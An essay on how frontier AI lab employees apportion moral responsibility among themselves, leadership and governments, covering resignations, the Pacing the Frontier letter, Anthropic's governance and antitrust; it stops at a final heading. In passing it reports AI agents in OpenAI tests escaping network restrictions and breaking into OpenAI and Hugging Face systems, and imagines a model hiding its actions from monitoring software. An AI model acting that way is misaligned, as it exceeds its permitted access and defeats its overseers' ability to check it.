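# How AI lab employees divide moral responsibility between themselves, leadership and governments

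## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best known. Many people who work at these companies say the technology they build could do great harm, and some think it could kill everyone. They disagree about whether responsibility for such harm lies with the people who do the work, the executives who direct it, or the governments that allow it.

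In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers who both feared the dangers of AI responded in opposite ways. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned on 8 September. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he said both companies put beating their rivals ahead of safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger, but he stayed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and believes that Anthropic "is trying its best". Fear of AI therefore can't fully explain why one man left and the other stayed. They seem to differ on whether the company deserves trust, and perhaps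 on what an employee owes to everyone else.

### Who can decide what

Lab employees do such different jobs that a single verdict on their moral responsibility is unlikely to fit them all. Pretraining researchers such as Coxon work on the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Product teams turn the trained model into products for customers. Safety researchers test models for dangerous behaviour and try to train it out, and policy staff deal with governments. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), an independent job tracker, counted 749 open posts in 33 teams at OpenAI in August 2026. Those open longest included one for an alignment researcher and one for a software engineer in power management.

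An employee can decide whether to take on a task, object or leave, but usually not whether a project stops. Any worker on a Toyota production line may pull a cord that halts the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for the same protection from punishment for anyone at an AI company who challenges a decision.

Executives decide which models to train, when to release them and how much to spend on safety. They can also pause work, as OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were doing with some evaluations after models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. But they can't make a rival slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale, concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but will slow down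 only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. If they and the employees vote together, they can overrule the trust that is meant to take over once enough founders leave. So "the leadership" at Anthropic means a handful of people, though the staff have a small formal share in its power.

A government can bind every company in its territory, but its rules stop at the border. It may also depend on those companies for its operations or for tax revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues complain that different parties now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure to connect them. This slightly overstates the separation, since a company can stop its own work. But nobody can currently stop all the companies, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is why each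 company, acting alone and in good faith, moves faster than any of the companies thinks wise.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made up a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many meanings the word "responsible" has. Johnson retells it in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but a court found him criminally responsible. Hart took four senses of the word from the story. Two of them, having duties that come with a role and causing an outcome, matter a good deal in arguments about AI labs, as do blame and the duty to act next. The other two, legal liability and the mental capacity to answer for one's acts, matter less.

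A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, helped bring it about. This doesn't imply fault. Someone who unknowingly presses the button that sets off a bomb has still caused the explosion. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as a captain's duty to passengers.

Johnson sets further conditions for blame. She says people typically deserve it when they could understand and control what they were doing, and caused harm by doing something they should not have done. Her example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door, so a burglar gets in.

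Forward-looking responsibility concerns what should happen next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes it as a moral charge to bring about a better state of affairs, and credits Robert Goodin with the point that whoever caused a harm may not be the one who can remedy it. Van de Poel and colleagues, in a book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguish five meanings of "responsibility", two of them forward-looking.

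In a real event, the four can fall on different people. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The researchers who trained the agents and whoever built the test network were among the causes. A smaller group presumably had the duty to keep the tests sealed.

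Whether anyone in that group deserves blame depends on what they knew and what they should have known. Engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The political theorist Dennis Thompson holds in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the engineers met that test. The responsibility for preventing the next such incident might belong to someone outside the group, such as the executive who sets the monitoring budget, or to a legislature with the power to require outside checks.

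The different senses of responsibility are easy to confuse. An engineer who says that safety is a matter for government may be making a sensible claim about who is best placed to act, but that claim doesn't settle whether the engineer is helping to cause the harm. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of AI, reports that a developer called Divya said in 2021 that responsibility for the social effects of AI does not necessarily lie with any specific group. Divya then suggested that only developers who know how the data flows through a system could remove its bias. The two remarks seem to conflict unless the first is about blame and the second is about who should fix the problem.

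### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Thompson (1980) gave this difficulty its standard name, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, and later applied it to oil companies and banks.

Suppose a test at an AI lab shows that a new model sometimes hides what it is doing from the software that monitors it. The engineer who finds this writes it up and leaves the decision about release to the executives, since that is their job. The executives see that a competitor will release a similar model within weeks and that no law forbids them to release theirs. They conclude that waiting makes sense only under a rule that binds everyone. A legislator who could propose such a rule can't judge how serious the test result is, and asks technical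 experts. The experts who know most about it work at the lab, and one of them is the engineer. The lab releases the model while the legislator is still seeking advice.

Each person in the story can defend what they did without lying. Each places the forward-looking responsibility on the next person, until it returns to the first. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) adds that when many people are involved, those who share responsibility are less likely to see that they do. This may sometimes be an honest mistake, and sometimes what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, in which people act against their own standards without blaming themselves.

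Thompson thinks the two usual ways of assigning blame in an organisation both distort the idea of responsibility. One is to blame whoever is at the top. Thompson observes that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and that the search for anyone else responsible often ends there. The other is to blame the organisation as a whole, which makes every member equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each one did.

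Thompson's own remedy starts by describing the outcome more narrowly. Nobody can pin the whole environmental damage of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill on one person, but someone did skip the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, no one person is responsible for "the harm done by AI", but a few people are responsible for the decision to release a particular model after a bad test result. Thompson concedes that the harm can still exceed the sum of the individual faults. To cover the remainder, he proposes appointing people in advance to monitor how the organisation works and get its defects fixed, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. They would need to be independent of the organisation and know it intimately. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because people tend to get inside knowledge through friendships with insiders.

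Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call the conclusion that responsibility goes missing "too quick" and attribute it mainly to faulty method. If they are right, the engineer, the executives and the legislator may each be responsible for something definite, and the task is to specify what. Thompson's position is close to this, since he also thinks that people give up on individual responsibility too early.

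The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Virginia Held's case of a crowd of strangers who watch an attack that none of them could have stopped alone. Held argues that they are responsible, as a group, for failing to organise themselves. Lab employees are much better placed to organise than these strangers, because they already know one another and share an employer. Each employee may be unable to prevent a harm alone, but that doesn't settle what they ought to do.

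### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when an organisation they belong to goes wrong. They can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book, notes that exit ends a person's complicity, meaning their responsibility for a wrong they knowingly take part in. Exit can also alert the organisation to a problem. Voice often involves more stress and sacrifice than exit.

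Hirschman argued that the freedom to leave does not always help dissatisfied members of an organisation. If the members who care most can leave easily, they tend to go first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained loudest. By this argument, private schools draw away the parents who would otherwise have pushed for better public ones. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, Hirschman wrote that those in charge may want to offer some way out to people "whose voice might be uncomfortable".

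A researcher who leaves one lab can join another or start one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic before he quit the industry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company they presented as more careful. That may have done some good, but it also meant they could no longer argue their case inside OpenAI, and it added another competitor at the frontier.

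The trade-off between exit and voice is only partial. Managers may listen more closely to someone they are afraid of losing, and a resignation can itself draw public attention. By Huamani's account, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but he lost the chance to object to the next decision from inside. Leaving ends a person's contribution to future work but doesn't undo past contributions, and a former employee who knows something important may still be the one who should act on it.

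### What the evidence can bear

There is little direct evidence about how lab employees divide responsibility, and most of it is what some of them have chosen to post, sign or tell a reporter. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. One mass statement was an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune reports that more than 1,100 lab employees signed it, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, puts the number at more than 1,300. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of conviction.

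The main weakness is that these people chose to speak, so they are not a representative sample of those who work at the labs. Very worried staff have the most reason to speak, and well-off staff can best afford to. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He may well be right, but that is one insider's impression. Critics suspect that the warnings are hype meant to raise the companies' valuations. Axios replies that its writers had been talking with dozens of people inside the labs for months and found them increasingly frightened. Dozens of private conversations are harder to dismiss as marketing than a public post, although reporters also hear mostly from people who are willing to talk.

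Other evidence is less direct. Surveys and interviews can reach people who would never post, but they often cover AI researchers or developers in general. Experiments on how people shed responsibility and research on whistleblowing (an insider disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it) come mostly from other workplaces. None of this research does much to explain why employees at a frontier lab stay silent. A pretraining engineer who has said nothing in public might trust the chief executive, be waiting for a law, have given up, or just be busy, and an outsider can't tell which.

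## Trusting the company and its leaders

Some engineers at frontier labs may stay silent because they believe the work does far more good than harm, so they see no wrong for anyone to answer for. Others may stay silent because, although they think the work could be dangerous, they believe it is the leaders' job to weigh the danger. The same person can hold both beliefs until a test finds something alarming. An engineer who relied on the benefits then has to reconsider, while one who relied on the leaders only has to pass the result up to them.

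### The case for trust

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has warned AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. For a researcher who thinks the cure is far more likely than the catastrophe, delay also does harm, because patients die while they wait. People don't blame a vaccine developer for a rare side effect if the developer took proper care and the vaccine saves many more people than it hurts. By the same reasoning, someone who helps build a useful model has done nothing that needs excusing. Many AI researchers say in surveys that they expect AI to do more good than harm, so a lab employee who believes this isn't necessarily rationalising.

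The comparison with vaccines is limited because a patient can usually refuse a vaccine, but nobody can opt out of a risk to everyone. Believing that AI is good overall also doesn't settle whether a company should release a particular model in a particular week.

The argument for leaving the risk to the leaders, which doesn't depend on the benefits, is partly that they know more. Executives see results from every team, the company's finances and whatever governments tell them in private, while an engineer who works on one part of training sees little of this. If thousands of employees each acted on a private estimate of the danger, the person with the most extreme view would in effect set policy, since one person is enough to leak a model or disable a safeguard. Leaders also have the authority to act on what they learn, and outsiders know whom to blame if they choose badly. The engineer still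 has to work honestly and report bad results, but responsibility for the decision, including any blame, belongs to the leaders who make it.

Most organisations, including hospitals, work this way. But the engineer still has to judge for themselves whether these particular leaders deserve the trust.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff made that judgement in public in November 2023. On the 17th, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The board gave in, and Altman returned less than a week after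 his dismissal.

One explanation is loyalty to Altman, whom many of the staff knew. They hardly knew the directors, who gave them almost no reason to change their minds. Another explanation is money. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Group pressure probably mattered too, since people who haven't signed are conspicuous once most of their team has. The threat also carried little risk, because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone.

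All of these motives would produce the same list of names, so the number of signatures isn't evidence for one over another. But Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, signed the letter after voting to dismiss Altman, which simple loyalty doesn't explain very well. Fear that the company would collapse might explain it, and many other signatories may have shared that fear.

The signers overruled the board, whose formal job was to judge whether the chief executive served the mission, so whatever their motives, they were not deferring to authority in general. They also showed that lab employees have a great deal of power when they act together. Anyone who signed would find it hard to argue afterwards that staff have no influence over big decisions.

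### How decent employees can make up an irresponsible company

Trusting one's colleagues is not enough reason to trust the company. Vojta Kovarik argues in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that an AI company could take risks that almost everyone in it would reject. Kovarik imagines a company with two options. It can race ahead, with a 10% chance of destroying the world and no benefit otherwise, or go slowly and lose 20% of its market share for certain. A company that cared only about money would find the end of the world no worse than bankruptcy, since it loses everything either way. If its value is proportional to its market share, racing costs it 10% of that value on average and going slowly costs 20%, so it should race.

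High pay could explain why employees who dread that outcome help to bring it about, but Kovarik looks for mechanisms that would work on decent people too. One is selective hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10% and applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If the company ends up hiring only people who put the risk below 5%, the average estimate inside will be 2.5%. Everyone there is sincere and can point to clever colleagues who agree with them, but that agreement is weak evidence because the company hired only people with low estimates.

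Divided information can also hide a danger. Recognising the danger may take three facts, each known to a different team. If the teams rarely talk, they can all work carefully without anyone seeing it. Leaders could miss it too, because they see more than the engineer only if the facts reach them.

Objecting alone is also hard. If the company replaces anyone who refuses with someone who complies, the project goes ahead and only the objector is worse off. Each employee then has a reason to comply even if they all object to the project. Kovarik still advises people not to comply, since replacing them causes delay and the replacement is probably less skilled. Kovarik expects most of this to develop without anyone planning it, because companies whose habits help their profits tend to outcompete others.

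An OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao replied with a less sinister explanation. Leogao called selective hiring "very real" but said much of it is self-selection: many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and some who care a lot leave because of the stress. Leogao considered divided information less important in explaining why people aren't worried, and said teams in any big company fail to talk to each other unless someone keeps making them. In leogao's account, resources go to work obviously useful to the company, so alignment research does best when it also improves a product or prevents an embarrassing failure.

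In the reply, leogao guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI staff don't take the risk of extinction seriously. Another commenter called this insane, given what the heads of the labs say in public. leogao thought it was normal and doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about delivery drones. leogao wrote that "for most people in the world, their job is just a job" and that they also care about money, pleasant coworkers and their families. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, which made it hard to maintain any shared belief. Someone objected that OpenAI had not started out like this. If people with strong views on safety keep declining to join, or leaving because they feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered them out.

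This is one insider's guess about one company, made when OpenAI was serving GPT-5. The mass letter of July 2026 suggests that worry has since spread, or at least that more people will admit to it. But if leogao was even partly right, many silent employees have never thought much about the risk, rather than having decided to trust their leaders with it. Thompson holds that ignorance excuses people only when it isn't negligent, and that excuse is hard to claim for employees whose own chief executive has warned that the product might kill everyone.

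Other employees have thought about it and believe their company will use its power better than whichever rival would replace it. One commenter found this sensible for people who know that about their company, but worrying when staff at so many companies believe it, since they can't all be right.

### When deference is justified

It makes sense for employees to defer to a leader who is likely to decide better than they would, by their own standards. The leader has to be better informed than they are and want roughly the same things, because a well-informed leader with different aims will be better at achieving something they don't want. The leader must also be removable, since employees may be mistaken about the leader's knowledge or aims and may find out only later. Experiments on obedience suggest that people often defer without checking whether a leader meets these conditions.

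Being well informed is also a more specific quality than being a good person or running a good organisation. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, another LessWrong post, describes a conversation with someone who was listing organisations they trusted with advanced AI. They seemed to be choosing organisations for their general trustworthiness. The list included Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and which the post describes as not reliable enough for that kind of work. An employee can be right that the chief executive is honest without knowing whether the company can handle a dangerous model.

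Anthropic is a good test case because it has published more than most labs about who controls it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned share sale, describes two centres of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

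Anthropic's founders are surely better informed than its employees, since they run the company and several of them are AI researchers. Its trustees may not be. Anthropic says they are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are accomplished, but Mowshowitz seems right that they look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. A safety researcher at Anthropic may well understand a bad test result better than anyone whose job is to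 check the founders.

The trustees also have few ways to act on what they learn. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, though they can give advice and choose directors. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the company must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This is a real safeguard, but it might not cover an ordinary product launch.

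**Do they share the employee's aims?** Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Both facts make it less likely that money is the founders' main motive. But Lichtenberg's figures imply that each founder owns about 1.4% of the company, worth some $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL expects. Each would still have about $4 billion after the pledge.

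A bigger problem is that founders and employees can both want AI to go well but disagree about what that takes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself so that Anthropic doesn't lose to its rivals. Many people who fear extinction fear this plan. An employee who shares that fear can respect the founders' motives and still have no reason to defer to them on whether AI should improve itself. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. That may just be how companies talk to investors, but then either the investors or the staff are getting an inaccurate account.

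On paper, the trust can have the company's leaders removed, because it chooses most of the board, which supervises management. In practice, the trust has not always used its power. According to loops, in early October it had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board. That left three directors it had chosen and three it hadn't, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, entitled to break a tie. Public shareholders won't be much help, since the founders can outvote them on nearly everything. The founders lose their special share only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. But Lichtenberg notes that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

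It is also unclear who can remove the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older forum post, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October. The trustees choose their own successors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the company's governance weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. The October filing partly answers the charge of opacity, but it does little to show that the trust would prevail in a dispute.

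If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust, the outcome of such a fight might depend on the staff. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff made the decision impossible to sustain. Employees who trust the chief executive because the board can remove him, but who would walk out if it did, are helping to destroy their own reason for trusting him. Staff who take this argument seriously could promise not to join a campaign against the board.

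Anthropic's structure gives an employee fairly good grounds to think that the founders are well informed and not mainly after money, but much weaker grounds to think that anyone could stop them if they were wrong.

### An objection from inside OpenAI

David Robinson was in a good position to judge whether OpenAI's leaders deserved trust. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches and resigned after three and a half years (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, The News International, 2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. In an interview for NPR, he said that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken'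 tech culture*, 2026).

Robinson's argument is about OpenAI's method more than its motives. The company uses what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. If he is right, honest and well-informed leaders would not be enough to prevent failures, because the company's way of learning depends on things going wrong.

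OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. This is probably true, but Robinson had already granted that the company improves its safeguards after each problem. A better defence would be that small failures in real use reveal dangers that no amount of testing would find, so a company that waited for certainty would learn less. That works as long as the failures stay small enough to learn from. A nuclear operator can't rely on meltdowns to learn how to prevent them, and Robinson evidently thinks that AI is becoming dangerous in the same way.

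Robinson's resignation alone can't show what most of OpenAI's safety staff believe. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that the company had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, though there is no known link to his departure. His case still weakens the claim that employees would worry less if they could see what the leaders see, because the safety evidence he saw for a dozen launches left him more worried.

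## Leaving the decision to governments

An employee who no longer trusts the company's leaders can still think that someone else should decide how fast to build AI, and many lab employees think governments should. They argue that a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to rivals, so its restraint may do little to reduce the danger. A government can order all the companies to slow down, inspect them and fine any that cheat, and only governments can make treaties with China.

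Employees also have no mandate to decide for everyone else. Most people whom AI could harm will never work at a lab or own shares in one, but in a democracy they can vote out a government that handles the danger badly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) concedes on OpenAI's behalf that the labs largely set their own rules at present, and wants democratically accountable standards instead. An engineer who agrees can reasonably say that voters should decide how much risk is acceptable. But the US government's mandate is only partial, because most of the people at risk live in other countries and can't vote in US elections.

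### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than a thousand of them. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

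SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 signatories at publication. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 1,324 on 2 August. Press totals differ mostly because they were taken on different dates. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised the statement.

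*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The employees were therefore not defying their managers. In an earlier open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, staff at Google and OpenAI had made demands of their own leaders.

The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to check that everyone did, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

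Seventy of them added personal comments. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces these and the list of names, both copied from the site on the first day. The comments show that people who endorsed the same sentence disagreed widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Luke Bennett, also of Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would at least be better than a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he was wary of what any government might do with such powerful technology.

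Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed the letter. Six weeks later Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed, so people who want governments to act can evidently make different choices about whether to keep working at a lab. The letter has 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total. Some of these signatories may have feared consequences at work even though their employers approved of the letter, or they may just have wanted privacy.

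### Two labs and a penalty

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the table, two labs, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

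| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 points by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is one point better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both labs race, even if neither is reckless or greedy, and they get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by slowing down.

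A government could change these payoffs by imposing a penalty of 2 on any lab that races. If the other lab slows down, racing then yields 2 and slowing down yields 3. If the other lab races, racing yields −1 and slowing down yields 0, so slowing down is the better choice whatever the other lab does. If the penalty works, neither lab ever has to pay it. This is why a chief executive can sincerely ask for a law against something the company is doing.

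However, the law has to be enforced well. If the penalty is 2 and inspectors catch a racing lab only 40% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.8, which is less than the one-point advantage of racing. To deter racing, they need to catch racing labs more than half the time. Much of model training happens inside data centres and looks the same from outside whether or not a lab is keeping to a limit, so better tools for checking matter as much as the size of the fine. The signers asked for both technical and governance tools.

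A foreign rival makes the problem harder. Suppose a foreign lab that the law doesn't cover keeps racing and takes the lead, so that a joint slowdown is worth only 0.5 to A and B, while the other payoffs stay the same. If the law made both labs slow down, they would be worse off than in the original race. A penalty of 2 wouldn't even be enough to make them slow down, because a lab that raced while the other slowed down would still get 2 after the penalty. Alex Zhao of OpenAI commented on the statement that coordination between American labs could be straightforward and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. If he is right, a law that covers only American labs would solve the easier part of the problem.

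The payoffs also leave out everyone except the labs. The public might prefer a slowdown even if it ruined both companies, and a government with democratic authority could impose one for that reason.

The payoff of 4 for racing alone is also doubtful. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, wrote that AI "could easily do as much damage to its creators as to anyone else". If racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner may lose control of what it builds, each lab does best to slow down as long as the other does, and races only if it fears the other will. The labs would then mainly need assurance about each other, and the statement may have supplied some. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got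 involved.

Labs that compete year after year have another way to avoid racing. Suppose each lab slows down until the other races, and then races forever. A lab that races first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Slowing down is then the better policy for any lab that values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But this requires that the labs can see each other racing and that there is a next round, which there won't be if automated research gives the leader a permanent lead.

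So the claim that no company can slow down alone is roughly right for companies with these payoffs. It is much less informative about employees, who aren't in the table because the model treats each lab as a single player. But OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could change what their company did within days.

### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law would be an obstacle for labs that wanted to give each other assurances. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to release better products more slowly looks a lot like one. Good intentions may not help much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't allow competitors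 to decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one. Three months earlier, Felstead had argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that policymakers already have the tools to solve this problem. One is a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, though such a letter doesn't stop private parties from suing.

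Four subscribers to AI services did sue, on 18 September 2026. Six days earlier, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for an actual slowdown and said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support because they are "legally challenging". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs say this was an illegal deal that reduces the value of their subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. That part of the case looks weak, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government, even by competitors.

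The plaintiffs oppose companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. In effect, they argue that each company is morally responsible for its own safety and shouldn't be able to wait for the others. That would be a good rule if companies could follow it without putting themselves at too great a disadvantage, but in the two-lab model they can't.

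AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to make their own deals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

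The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreed slowdown would save the biggest labs a great deal of money and might protect their lead over smaller ones. But the suspicion is mainly a reason for the government to write the rules itself, since companies don't need an exemption to obey a law. If officials refuse the exemption and also oppose a law, a company can only slow down alone, which is the option it is least likely to take.

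### The atomic scientists of 1945

The scientists who built the atomic bomb disagreed over whether statesmen alone should decide on its use. In June 1945 seven of them at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, led by James Franck, sent the War Department a report. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of observers from other countries, before using it on Japan. They said they were speaking because they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind had not heard of, and they did not claim authority over national policy.

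J. Robert Oppenheimer and three other scientific advisers reported to the government a few days later. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised, although their own recommendation was not purely technical.

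In July Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project, gathered about 70 signatures for a petition to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, declined to help. He told Szilard that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of helping. The petition went through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombs fell.

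Everyone in this dispute accepted that the president would make the decision, but they disagreed about whether the people who had built the weapon should try to influence him. A lab employee today who leaves the decision to governments can likewise take Szilard's position or Oppenheimer's. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI took something like Szilard's view when he commented on the July statement. He wanted democratic processes to set the pace of AI, and pointed out that they can't do so if the public and policymakers lack the necessary information, much of which is inside the labs.

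The comparison fails in one important respect, because private companies are building frontier AI and will carry on unless a government steps in. In 1945 the US government had commissioned the bomb, owned it and was about to decide what to do with it, so deferring to the statesmen meant accepting a decision that they would certainly make. An employee who defers to governments today may be relying on them for a decision that they never make.

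### Is asking for a law enough?

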